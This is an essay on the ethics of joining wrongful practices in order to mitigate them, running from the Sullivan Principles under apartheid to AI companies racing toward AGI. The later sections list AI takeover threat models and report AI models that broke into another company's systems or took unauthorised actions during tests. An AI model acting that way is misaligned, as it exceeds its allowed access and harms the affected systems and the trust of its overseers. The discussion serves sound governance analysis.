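A purist can reply that the comparison is lopsided, because a person who joins is certain to do whatever wrong the job involves but may fail to prevent the greater one. Garcia Gibson answers that the person should weight the greater wrong by the chance of preventing it.

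That deals with honest uncertainty but not with the self-serving bias that Hall and Glover warned about. Garcia Gibson replies that bias also distorts judgments about which acts are wrong. He imagines a politician who is secretly a thief and persuades herself that punishing thieves is evil. If she is a purist, she will then let crime rise rather than punish anyone.

The example works, but it doesn't help someone deciding whether to accept a job offer. She has a motive to believe both that the work is harmless and that she will do a great deal of good in it, and either mistake would push her towards accepting. She should therefore accept only if she expects to prevent much more evil than she would do. Hill reached a similar rule by a different argument.

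### Knowledge and influence inside

Some things can be learned or changed only from inside. A prison doctor sees injuries that visitors never see, and an official can object to a plan before his superiors have publicly committed to it. Outside critics often depend on insiders for their evidence.

Purists reply that insiders come to share the aims of the practice. Pruss gave the same warning about people who cooperate with wrongdoers. An insider learns to phrase her objections in ways her managers will accept, and later stops raising the ones they won't accept. After a few years she may judge her success by the organisation's own measures.

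A participant can protect her independence by keeping a profession or an income elsewhere, staying close to people who oppose the practice, and writing down at the start what she thinks is wrong with it, so that a friend can read it back to her each year. These precautions probably help, but colleagues listen to her partly because they regard her as one of them, and they may trust her less the more independent she stays. A pragmatist therefore can't count on her having both an insider's full influence and an outsider's full independence.

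### Margalit, Biggar and Coady

Several philosophers reject both a general ban on taking part and a general permission. Avishai Margalit, for example, accepts many political compromises but never "rotten" ones. Biggar quotes him as defining a rotten compromise as an agreement to establish or maintain an inhuman regime, meaning one of systematic cruelty and humiliation. Margalit thinks the clearest example is an agreement to maintain a racist regime.

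Margalit distinguishes a fly in the ointment, a flaw that does not disqualify a whole agreement, from a cockroach in the soup, a flaw that does. He counts as a fly the clause in the Treaty of Versailles that blamed Germany for the First World War. He finds a cockroach in the Yalta agreement of February 1945, in which Roosevelt and Churchill accepted the return of Soviet citizens to Stalin, who had many of them executed, and went along with his rule over Eastern Europe. Margalit sees no evidence that the wartime alliance would have collapsed if they had insisted that the return be voluntary.

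His rule is clear for people who negotiate treaties but less clear for people who take jobs. A police chief plainly helps to maintain an inhuman regime. Whether a nurse in one of its prisons does too depends on how much support counts as maintaining it, which is the old problem of complicity.

Biggar thinks the rule condemns too much. His example is the Peace of Vereeniging, which ended the Second Boer War in 1902. The British had criticised the Boer republics in southern Africa for mistreating black Africans, but in the peace they left the question of African rights for the Boers to decide later. Biggar defends this because the British wanted to avoid another war and hoped to secure those rights eventually by political means. From this and other cases he draws eight marks of a bad compromise. A compromise is bad if the person who makes it:

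1. feels no regret;
2. accepts less of a good when she could have had more of it;
3. gives up a more important good for a less important one;
4. breaks an absolute moral rule;
5. abandons a good cause altogether;
6. postpones a good cause for reasons that are not weighty enough;
7. becomes complicit in an indubitable and certain injustice, to gain something fairly trivial and avoid costs she could bear;
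8. gives up a basic principle of justice, as opposed to a normal legal procedure.

The last of these comes from the 1998 Good Friday Agreement in Northern Ireland, under which paramilitary prisoners left jail early. Biggar defends their release because their convictions stood and the authorities could send them back to prison if they broke the conditions. He would object to a secret amnesty for one side.

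This list is useful to anyone considering a post, but two of the tests are too easy to pass. Biggar excuses the British at Vereeniging on the ground that they postponed the cause of African rights rather than abandoning it. Yet they set no date for returning to it, and South Africa did not hold a national election in which black people could vote equally until 1994. A promise to return to a cause is worth little without a date and someone who can insist on it. The seventh test requires the injustice to be certain, and few people who join a flawed practice are certain of what it will do. Biggar defends the Allies at Yalta partly because they could not have known what Stalin would do, though they may have strongly suspected it. A person deciding whether to take a job should act on strong suspicions as well.

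The Australian philosopher C. A. J. Coady developed the idea of extrication in a 1989 essay on nuclear deterrence. If a government comes to believe that its threat to destroy enemy cities is immoral, but scrapping the weapons overnight would make war more likely, it may have reason to keep them for a time, provided that it is really working to get rid of them. Extrication is more demanding than Biggar's idea of postponement, because people must already be acting on their intention to end the practice. It also applies mainly to people who are already inside, since someone who has not yet joined has nothing to extricate herself from, unless her job would be to close the institution down.

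### The Sullivan Principles

American companies in South Africa faced a similar choice under apartheid, the sort of racist regime Margalit had in mind. The white minority government took citizenship and political rights from Africans, who were 72 per cent of the population, and assigned them to "homelands" covering 13 per cent of the country.

Leon Sullivan, a Baptist minister from Philadelphia, joined the board of General Motors in 1971 and pressed the company to leave South Africa. By 1975, according to The Harvard Crimson, he had not persuaded any American company to go, so he changed tactics. In March 1977 he published a code of conduct, which General Motors and eleven other companies signed. According to *The Sullivan Principles* in The Christian Science Monitor, the signatories promised to desegregate their workplaces, treat all employees fairly, give equal pay for comparable work,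 train black staff for skilled and supervisory jobs, and promote more of them to management. A sixth principle committed them to improving their workers' lives more generally, but none of the six required a company to oppose apartheid itself.

Schmidt (1982) reports in *One Step--in the Wrong Direction* that 144 of roughly 350 American companies in South Africa had signed the Sullivan Principles by October 1981. Huber (1984) reports in *For U.S. Firms in South Africa, The Threat of Coercive Sullivan Principles* that 146 had signed by 1983 and that they had spent more than 78 million dollars on the code.

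Schmidt opposed the code, but she took most of her figures from the official progress report on the signatories. Of those that responded, 95 per cent said they had desegregated their facilities. In the year to June 1981, the pay of black workers (by which she means people the government classed as African, Coloured or Asian) rose 7 per cent more than that of white workers. But African and white employees rarely did the same jobs, so they rarely used the same locker rooms or qualified for equal pay. White people held 97 per cent of management posts. The black share of trainee supervisors fell from 72 per cent in 1979 to 42 per cent in 1981. Nearly all the companies said they supported their workers' right to join a union, but in 1980 only Ford and Kellogg had signed contracts with African unions.

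Outside pressure seems to have produced much of what the code achieved. Seidman concludes in *Monitoring Multinationals* that companies would not have adopted it without an organised protest movement, and that they complied only under sustained pressure. She also finds that managers based their idea of good conduct more on what the monitors emphasised than on substance. Huber, who attacked the code from a business perspective, complained that some companies spent over $100,000 on paperwork and still received a questionable failing grade. Both accounts suggest that managers had learned to aim for a good grade.

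Many of the people the code was supposed to help rejected it. FOSATU, a federation of black trade unions, called it camouflage for employers. Desmond Tutu, then general secretary of the South African Council of Churches, told Schmidt, "We do not want apartheid to be made more comfortable." Workers told her they would accept losing their jobs if it helped the struggle, even though calling for companies to withdraw was a serious crime. Not all black South Africans agreed. Mangosuthu Buthelezi, chief minister of the KwaZulu homeland, deeply regretted Sullivan's eventual call for withdrawal, according to *Disinvestment*. But the unions had a particularly good claim to speak for factory workers.

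The companies also supported the state in ways unrelated to how they treated their staff. According to Schmidt, American firms controlled 70 per cent of the South African computer market and 44 per cent of the market for petroleum products. Under a law of 1980, the government could designate a plant a "key point", which obliged the company to cooperate with the army during unrest and barred it from telling its parent company. A manager who had stayed to run a fair factory might have to help defend it against his own workers.

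Signatories employed 0.7 per cent of South Africa's black workers. Even if the code made apartheid 10 per cent less harmful for all of these employees, it would have reduced the total harm to black workers by only 0.07 per cent. Over ten years, that equals the harm apartheid did to black workers in about two and a half days. On this rough estimate, the companies did more harm than good if their presence prolonged apartheid by even a week.

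By the same arithmetic, if the code ended apartheid a week sooner, it did far more good than its workplace reforms suggest. Boston University's *The Sullivan Principles* explains that investors used the code to decide which companies' shares to sell, which gave opponents of apartheid some leverage. Sullivan also kept raising his demands. In 1984 he added the recognition of black unions to the code, according to The Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Sullivan Principles*. That year he also added a commitment to lobby against apartheid, which Multinational Monitor's *The Slippery Sullivan Principles* (1985) treats as public relations to fend off disinvestment. Whether the code shortened or prolonged apartheid matters much more than how many canteens it desegregated, but nobody has a reliable estimate.

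Sullivan had never treated the code as a reason to stay indefinitely. "I'm not here to keep American companies in South Africa," Huber quotes him as saying. In 1985 he announced that he would call for withdrawal unless apartheid had ended by 31 May 1987. He did so three days after that deadline, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Sullivan Urges U.S. Firms to Quit S. Africa*. He asked the nearly 200 remaining American companies to leave within nine months, and the United States to impose a trade embargo and break off diplomatic relations. He still thought the code had helped bring about change, but said that the main pillars of apartheid were still standing and black people still could not vote. He had agonised over what would happen to the companies' black workers, and hoped the new owners would promote equal opportunity.

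A council of 104 chief executives whose companies had signed the code opposed a general withdrawal, though it let each company decide for itself. Allan Murray, the head of Mobil, said they would now have to carry out the Sullivan Principles "without Sullivan". Sullivan had seen the code as a means of ending apartheid and gave up on it when it failed, but it had become part of these executives' case for staying. Critics had predicted this, and it is stronger evidence of legitimation than anything in the early progress reports. However, more than 100 American companies had sold their South African subsidiaries in the previous eighteen months, so many companies may not have needed persuading to leave, whether or not they had signed the code.

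Sullivan did not come to share the aims of the companies he worked with. It probably helped that he had a church in Philadelphia and did not depend on General Motors for his living or his reputation. His refusal was also harder to dismiss because he had already spent ten years trying reform. A June 1987 opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, *Leon Sullivan's Call Strengthens the Anti-Apartheid Movement*, welcomed his call on the movement's behalf, but it was published too early to show what the call achieved. Sullivan later described his code as only one of several significant efforts against apartheid, in a passage quoted in the publisher's description of *Economic Imperatives and Ethical Values*.

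### Conditions that both sides can accept

A strict purist would have refused to sign the code, while a strict pragmatist would have signed if the expected good outweighed the harm. Moderates on the two sides disagree less. A moderate purist accepts that one may sometimes work in a seriously wrong practice, but wants safeguards against becoming part of it. A moderate pragmatist also wants safeguards, because she knows people often overestimate the good they will do. Both could accept five conditions for taking part.

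1. The improvement is likely, and someone other than the participant can check it. The measure has to be something the victims care about. Auditors could easily confirm that a company had taken down its "whites only" signs, but its workers wanted unions and the vote.
2. There is no better route from outside. The participant should compare joining with the most useful thing she could do elsewhere, including public opposition. Comparing it with doing nothing makes almost any job look worthwhile.
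3. She dissents openly. She says in public that the practice is wrong and why she is in it, which makes it harder for others to use her name. If an employer forbids this, her name may be what he is paying for. A doctor who is secretly collecting evidence of torture can't speak out while she is there, but she can make sure that someone outside knows what she is doing.
4. She fixes a point for leaving before she starts, and tells people who will hold her to it. It can be a date, as it was for Sullivan, or an event, such as the first order to falsify a record.
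5. Her work does not expand the practice. It should not become larger, more capable or longer-lasting because she is there.

These conditions do not resolve the disagreement about constraints. The inspector at the slave port might meet all five and still have to sign false certificates, which a purist will say he must not do. A pragmatist will answer that the captives he could free would want him to sign.

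The conditions can also conflict. A participant who dissents openly may lose the influence she needs to improve anything. The fifth condition, the ban on expansion, is especially hard to meet because organisations usually hire people to make them work better. An engineer who makes a dangerous plant safer may also persuade its owners to build a second one. To avoid this, she would have to turn down some of the tasks she is best at, and a company would have to turn down some of its best customers. A car maker in Port Elizabeth could have desegregated its canteen, promoted black supervisors and recognised their union, and still have failed this condition by selling trucks to the army.

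## Firms that enter an AI race in order to make it safer

Several companies are competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every kind of mental work at least as well as the most capable people. Some of their leaders also warn that AGI could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic is the clearest example. Researchers who had left OpenAI after a dispute with its executives founded the company in 2021, saying they wanted to put safety first. Its Claude models are now among the most capable in the world. The companies that signed the Sullivan Principles were already doing business in South Africa, but Anthropic's founders added a new competitor to a race they considered dangerous.

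### The case for entering

Their argument is a version of the pragmatic answer:

1. Other companies will build very powerful AI whether or not a careful company joins them.
2. A careful company that works at the frontier, on the most capable models, can do better safety research, set standards that its rivals copy and tell governments what is coming.
3. These benefits outweigh the harm the company does by speeding up the race.
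4. So the careful company should join.

The companies make most of these claims in their own documents. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January that humanity was entering a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable". OpenAI says in its 2018 charter that it has to be at the cutting edge because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. Anthropic explains why it would not stop alone in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

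To support the third premise, a company has to estimate how much its entry would speed up AI as well as how much good it would do. Suppose that each extra year the world has to prepare lowers the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points, and that the careful company's research and example lower it by another 3. Joining the race would then reduce the risk only if it brought powerful AI forward by less than eighteen months. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but a company that counts only the 3 points hasn't shown that joining would reduce the risk.

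### Would others build it anyway?

Critics on AI safety forums argue that Anthropic's founders were, in effect, moderate accelerationists. They begin with the founders' earlier work at OpenAI, where Amodei co-led the team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that led to ChatGPT. The journalist Karen Hao reports that some colleagues wanted to enlarge the models gradually, but he insisted on training GPT-3 with all ten thousand chips of a new supercomputer. He and several future Anthropic co-founders also published "scaling laws", which describe how a model improves as developers add data, computing power and parameters. The critics object that publishing these laws showed competitors how to build better models.

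One reason for going ahead was that somebody else would soon have done the same, but Hao's reporting counts against this. Google had invented the type of model OpenAI was using, but its leaders declined to put their resources into one giant version even after seeing GPT-3. Chinese companies also held back until ChatGPT showed that such models could make money. If Hao is right, this premise was weak when the researchers began to rely on it, and their own work helped to make it true.

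The premise that the race would continue without any one firm is much stronger now, since OpenAI and Google would carry on if Anthropic closed tomorrow. This supports staying in the race more than it supports having entered, because a company cannot justify helping to start a race by pointing out that the race is now under way.

Even if others will now build AGI anyway, that does not determine how fast they will go. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) examine the view that a country, usually the United States, should try to build AGI first because AGI would let its owner dominate everyone else. People who hold this view see the race as a prisoner's dilemma. In the paper's illustration, each side scores 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a side that races alone scores 4 and leaves the other with 0. Each side therefore does better by racing whatever the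 other does, although both would prefer that neither raced.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this picture leaves out most of the cost. A country in a hurry sacrifices some safety for speed, and they describe five separate ways in which that could end in catastrophe:

- AI systems with the wrong goals could take control.
- A small group could use obedient systems to seize power.
- A country could start a war to stop its rival from getting AGI.
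- Rapid changes could weaken one institution after another until society broke down.
- People could gradually hand so many decisions to AI that they lost control without any single system disobeying.

These dangers rest on different assumptions, so someone who dismisses one still has to answer the others. If each had an independent 5 per cent chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be about 23 per cent. The paper also questions whether the winner could dominate the losers. It accepts that racing might make sense against an opponent who was certain to race, but finds such certainty implausible, partly because each side influences the other, as the two builders did in the earlier example.

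*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) concludes, in an update from October, that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence" and that the United States should avoid provoking it. If so, an American company that speeds up because of China may be responding to a race that has not yet started, and its own progress could start one.

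A defender of Anthropic could reply that both papers are mainly about countries, and that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing as driven primarily by the wish to get there faster, whereas Anthropic's aim is safety. That is a fair reply to the charge that Anthropic has bad motives. But its rivals respond to how capable its next model is, whatever Anthropic's motives are.

### What a careful company can do at the frontier

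Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also set out the best case for the second premise. Methods that make a weak model safe may fail on a stronger one, so researchers need strong models to study, and strong models can do some of the research themselves. Slowing AI development overall would then slow safety research too. This is a good reason for safety researchers to have access to frontier models, but a weaker reason for them to build a company that sells such models. It also mostly concerns the first of the five dangers, since knowing how to make AI obey its owner does little to prevent a war over who owns it.

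Rivals have copied some of Anthropic's practices. In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its scaling policy, which set capability thresholds that would trigger stronger safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later adopted similar frameworks. This is the best evidence that a careful company can change what others do, though all three companies wrote their own rules and can change them.

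In the summer of 2026 the influence also ran the other way. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during an internal test. Anthropic then disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. One of its models, Claude Mythos 5, had taken unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. The model apparently continued to believe it was in a simulation despite evidence that it was on the live internet. Both companies brought in METR, an independent evaluation group, and built monitoring tools that can halt a model automatically.

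So a standard can spread from OpenAI as well as from Anthropic, and an accident may spread it faster than example does. The episode also shows that a careful company can cause the kind of incident it joined the race to prevent. But the British government learned how a frontier model behaves before its general release, which was possible only because a developer cooperated.

Anthropic's record of advising governments is mixed. Critics point to SB 1047, a California AI safety bill of 2024. Anthropic asked legislators to let the state sue only once a catastrophe had happened or was imminent, and it never formally endorsed the bill, even after legislators accepted most of its requests. The company answered that safety practice was too new to write into law, and that it had found its own policy full of ambiguities when it first applied it to a product. It has since asked for more regulation, and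 Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) supports binding rules for frontier models. By July, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all called in writing for regulation of frontier AI.

### Promises made before the race got close

OpenAI promises in its charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. OpenAI did not ask its rivals to promise the same. It also kept the right to decide which rivals were safe enough to help, and a company in a close race has a strong incentive to decide that none of them is.

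It is unclear whether the promise still holds. Euronews (2026) reports that the new principles OpenAI issued in April do not include it, although the charter was still on the company's website in June. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, found that the company had also dropped the word "safely" from its mission when it restructured as a for-profit business. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention that OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on how to control very capable AI, reportedly failed to deliver it, and disbanded the team in 2024.

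Anthropic's best-known promise was to stop training its models if they reached a dangerous level of capability before it could make them safe. It dropped this pledge in February 2026. Semafor quotes an executive who said that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic now divides its policy into things it plans to do regardless and recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It keeps three promises that depend on its rivals:

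| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It clearly leads, with a model that could automate AI research | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Every rival with such a model, or close to one, has strong safeguards | To match them, and to delay until it does |
| A rival adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

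None of these covers a close race in which at least one rival is careless. In that case Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause. Yet people who argue for entering the race describe this same situation, and it is when the public would most want to know what the careful company will do.

Anthropic argues in its defence that the old promise might have made the world less safe by handing the lead to someone worse. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, describes a rather negative first reaction but points out that the company did not lower any safeguard already in place. The company also became more open by adding regular public reports on the risks of its models and a published list of safety goals.

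But Anthropic acknowledges that it had not yet faced the situation it fears, in which it pauses alone while others race ahead. It withdrew the promise because it expected that keeping it would come to require too great a sacrifice. Outsiders had relied on the promise, and some say employees had told them the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to break it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider every AI company's safety promises worthless. This harms Anthropic's strategy of leading by example. A rival that wants to abandon a promise can now cite a company known for being careful as a precedent.

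### Who can hold the company to its word?

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company, appoints some of its directors and is supposed to protect its public mission. Critics argue that the trust does not bind the company. They object that it has chosen directors with experience of growing technology companies, such as Reed Hastings of Netflix, over people who know about AI risk. They also note that a key agreement with investors is secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the trust's appointees could dismiss the chief executive.

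The scaling policy partly supports them. The chief executive and one other officer normally decide whether Anthropic's safeguards are adequate. They also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the trust, so the trust has no veto. In May 2025, shortly before releasing a model that needed stronger protection, Anthropic narrowed its security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that the relevant dangers did not depend much on such theft, which may be true, but it did not need outside approval for the change.

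Anthropic has also strengthened some controls. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to demand an external review of a risk report and approve the reviewers. At least 200 employees see the full reports. The company also promises not to use contracts to stop staff from raising safety concerns. In 2024 critics had attacked it for using contracts this way.

One of Anthropic's rules applies to the excuse that someone worse would do it. The company may conclude that AI poses a high risk across the industry, but go ahead partly because its own models add little to that risk. If this reasoning plays a major part in the decision, the board and the trust must both approve the report. Anthropic must also publish how its safeguards compare with its competitors', what benefits it expects and what it has done to warn the public. Few people who appeal to replaceability have to document their reasoning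 like this. The rule's weakness is that the people checking the argument belong to the company that gains from it.

### What entry added to the pace

Anthropic was cautious at first about releasing models. It had a working version of Claude in the spring of 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, but kept it for research. In 2023 it wrote that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and some early investors understood Amodei to mean that it would never release a model more advanced than its competitors'. Employees have since said that this was never an explicit policy. In March 2024 the company released Claude 3 Opus and presented it as an advance on the best existing models, and it has often presented new models that way since.

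Another defence of this record is that a careful team that builds the most capable models first gains time to make them safe before anyone else catches up. The founders' critics reply that publications and product launches alerted competitors each time, so the lead did not last. OpenAI, for example, quickly turned GPT-3 into a commercial product, apparently against Amodei's wishes. He lacked the control over results that a team needs if it is relying on a lead.

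The other defence is that developing AI sooner reduces a "hardware overhang". If developers hold back while chips keep improving, someone may later use all the accumulated computing power at once and cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Paul Christiano, who worked with Amodei at OpenAI, has argued that this effect was real and large. The critics answer that buying more chips leads manufacturers to make more, so early spending may enlarge the supply it was meant to use up. Both effects are plausible, and nobody has measured which is greater.

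It is also hard to say how much of the pace is due to Anthropic. Without it, many of its researchers would have worked for other AI companies, and its investors might have funded those companies. But another strong competitor gives the others more reason to hurry, and Anthropic now speeds up research directly. Fortune (2026) reports Anthropic's announcement that Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code the company adds to its systems, and that its engineers produce about eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025. In the same announcement, *When AI Builds Itself*, Anthropic warns that the trend could lead to systems that build their own successors and are harder to control.

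In the earlier invented example, joining was worthwhile only if it sped up AI development by less than eighteen months. The critics guess that OpenAI, with the help of Anthropic's future founders, brought something like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. If the true figure were even half that, and Anthropic's entry had added another six months, the founders' work as a whole would need to have reduced the risk by considerably more than 3 points. It may have done so, but the founders bear the burden of showing it.

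### The front runner's burden

Bradley and Saad's *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) is mainly about AI systems that might have interests of their own, and that developers could wrong while making them safe. Bradley and Saad think we should delay such systems until we know how to avoid this. They respond to the objection that a race makes delay unrealistic by arguing that citing the race as a reason not to delay intensifies it, and that a front runner carries a special burden.

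The leading company cannot argue as easily as one in fourth place that its rivals would not slow down if it stopped, because they are hurrying to catch up with it. Lawfare quotes Anthropic's reply that a lone pause "would change who the front-runner is" without producing the missing public deliberation. This is probably right about a long pause, but it does not show that a short one would be useless. In 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI stopped some training for weeks and remained among the leading developers.

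A firm is also harder to replace than an employee. When George the chemist turns down a job, the laboratory can hire his rival within months. Only a few companies have the money, chips and experienced staff to train a frontier model, and a new company would need years to assemble them. Regulators and rivals also notice when a leading company changes course, whereas few people hear about a single resignation.

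If Anthropic stopped by closing down, its competitors would hire its researchers and rent its chips, and much of its capacity would soon be back in the race. If it paused instead, and used its researchers and chips only for safety research, that capacity would stay out of the race for as long as the pause lasted. The company would have to pay for this without new models to sell, and investors who had bought shares for the growth would object. A firm that might need to pause therefore has a reason to avoid depending on rapid growth. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause, but later versions left the promise out.

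### Offers to stop if others do

A company that thinks the race is unwise can say so and offer to stop on terms its rivals could accept. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed systems that would let developers check whether others had slowed down. It wrote that with such systems in place, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if its leading competitors could be shown to have done the same (quoted in Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts*). OpenAI had taken a different position the day before, saying that democratic governments should set the rules and that no single company should decide the pace, according to Chan and O'Brien's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* (2026).

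The accidents that summer brought Anthropic and OpenAI closer together. In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary (Fortune, 2026). Both companies endorsed the letter. By mid-September, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that development needed to slow down. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step, but that the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" rather than ad hoc decisions.

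Amodei has since made his conditions more explicit. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that in December he said he would support a pause only if it was verifiable and included China. He also doubted that such an agreement would last. *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (EconoTimes) lists the measures he preferred, including national regulation, chip export controls and limits on distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's output.

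Some of these measures are better evidence than others that a company wants the race to slow. Export controls and limits on distillation mainly hold back competitors, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that someone who only wanted to win would also favour slowing rivals. National regulation that restricts Anthropic's own training is much better evidence, especially if the company supports it before every competitor faces the same limits. A company about to sell shares to the public also makes a sacrifice when it tells investors it wants a law that could stop its next model.

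A company risks little by offering to pause when nobody can accept the offer. Anthropic's "We expect that we would" is a forecast, and it does not specify how long the pause would last or which developers would have to join. In a firmer offer, the company would specify both, state what inspection it would accept, and let inspectors into its own data centres first. Rivals would then have specific terms to accept or refuse. If Chinese developers refused, Anthropic would have better grounds for saying that they will not stop. It would have to pause if they accepted.

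American companies have a legal reason to hesitate before agreeing to pause, because competitors who agree to limit output may break antitrust law. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that this risk may deter useful cooperation, including agreements to pause at a set danger level, and proposes legislation or official guidance to protect it. Anthropic asked regulators for such guidance in 2024. It could go further by publishing a draft agreement that specifies the danger level and the inspectors' powers, and asking the government to approve it or say what must change.

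## Researchers who join AI companies they think are in an unwise race

Most employees of an AI company can't decide whether it pauses, only whether to work there. That choice divides people who think advanced AI could cause human extinction. In *What Deontological Bars?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander describes two camps among them. One wants to help the least irresponsible companies win the race, and the other wants to pause or ban the research. He reports that each camp is a little nervous that the other is crossing a deontological bar, or constraint.

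### The camp guard

People who want a pause suspect that a moral rule forbids supporting AI companies. Helping a company whose product has an 80 per cent chance of ending in disaster can look like endorsing evil, even if another company's product has a 90 per cent chance. People who work with the companies suspect that some kinds of mass activism are also forbidden, because a protest movement has to use crude slogans, accept unsavoury allies and keep out violent people who want to join.

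Alexander mentions a Twitter poll that posed the harshest version of the worry about joining AI companies. It asked whether you would become a concentration camp guard if you expected to get away with being only 90 per cent as brutal as your average colleague. The prisoners would suffer less if you took the job, so if taking it is wrong, it must be wrong for some reason other than its results.

Alexander looks for a rule that would explain such prohibitions. "Act as if everyone would do the same" forbids assassinating elected leaders, since every leader has some armed opponent who is sure the country would be better off without them. But it would also require Ukraine to abolish its army. "Don't be the first to break a norm that generally works" lets Ukraine keep its army, but it would also let a blogger exaggerate the merits of a good charity, because nobody can claim that bloggers generally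 avoid misinformation. Alexander's best attempt is that you shouldn't do what would be bad if everyone did it, unless the norm has broken down so that an enemy would take advantage of you for following it. Under this rule Ukraine may arm itself, but the blogger may not mislead his readers, because other bloggers' falsehoods aren't directed at him and he can survive without copying them.

Alexander concludes that neither side is currently crossing its bar. Tens of thousands of people already work for AI companies, so any norm against supporting them has broken down. He admits that the same reasoning would permit taking the job as a camp guard.

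But here he relies on the looser rule about broken norms, which he had already found inadequate. His final rule seems to forbid taking the guard's job, because the other guards are not taking advantage of a would-be guard who stays home. The AI researcher's case is less clear, because if careful people hold back and a careless company wins as a result, she may die along with everyone else, which makes her position more like Ukraine's. Whether the exception covers her depends on whether holding back would let someone worse win the race.

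It is odd for so much to depend on whether the person who refuses would be among the losers, since the prisoners suffer just as much either way. As with Glover's gas-chamber supervisor, it makes more sense to look at what each person would do at work. The guard beats people himself, but jobs at an AI company vary widely, and a rule against "supporting" the company treats them all alike.

### Does it matter what she believes?

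A forum user called TFD replied to Alexander in *Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs*. Nobody thinks there is a bar against working for a company that uses AI to help puppies, so any bar must depend on the danger. TFD argues that the bar applies only if the person taking the job believes in the danger herself. Deontologists often care about what people intend, and someone who expects her company to do no harm doesn't intend any. If critics condemn her anyway, their real complaint is that she has the facts wrong, and TFD thinks they should say so.

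One commenter objected that moral rules exist to override people's own calculations, so a rule has to bind even people who think it gives the wrong answer. TFD answered that a rule can refer to beliefs and still be the same rule for everyone. For example, a guest breaks the host's rule against destroying his things by smashing a glass on purpose, but not by dropping one by accident.

They may have had different beliefs in mind. It is reasonable to take into account a researcher's beliefs about what she is doing, such as that her company's models are harmless. But if she thinks the models could kill everyone and that the rule shouldn't apply to someone as careful as she is, her belief that she is exempt is the kind that rules are supposed to override.

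TFD's version also has to account for careless ignorance. A guest who juggles the host's glasses doesn't intend to break any, but the host can still complain. Molina handles this better by judging slave merchants on whether they could have discovered the truth with reasonable effort. By that standard, a researcher who has never read the arguments for AI risk can't excuse herself by saying she saw no danger, particularly when senior colleagues are warning about it in public.

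Convenient beliefs are harder to detect. Yoshua Bengio, whose deep learning research helped make today's AI possible, describes his own in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). For a long time he minimised colleagues' warnings, telling himself that any catastrophe was remote and that others would find the fixes. He now calls this motivated reasoning, "believing what I needed to believe" so he could keep doing work he loved. He was presumably sincere at the time, so on TFD's account he crossed no bar.

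A bar that depends only on what researchers believe is hardest on those who are frank about the risks, and it spares those who avoid thinking about them. A fairer bar would depend on what a researcher believes or would believe if she had examined the risks with nothing to gain. She can't fully judge that herself, but she can ask someone with no stake in the company.

### Why Carlsmith joined Anthropic

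In late 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, to help Anthropic write the specification that describes how its Claude models should behave. He explained the move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith 2025). He joined despite putting the probability that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits. He thinks Anthropic has a serious chance of playing an important part in such a disaster, and that everyone who works there should face this. He also thinks that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and that a wiser world would not let any of them try. The only viable justifications for trying, he thinks, appeal to the possibility that someone else will do it anyway.

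Even so, he thinks that Anthropic probably does more good than harm. He accepts much of the company's case for working at the frontier and considers it unusually likely to use its position well, but he weighs this against what it adds to the race. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. In his footnotes he warns that this comparison may mislead, because Anthropic's staff would be doing something else if the company didn't exist. He also distrusts any story in which the company does good while severely damaging its business.

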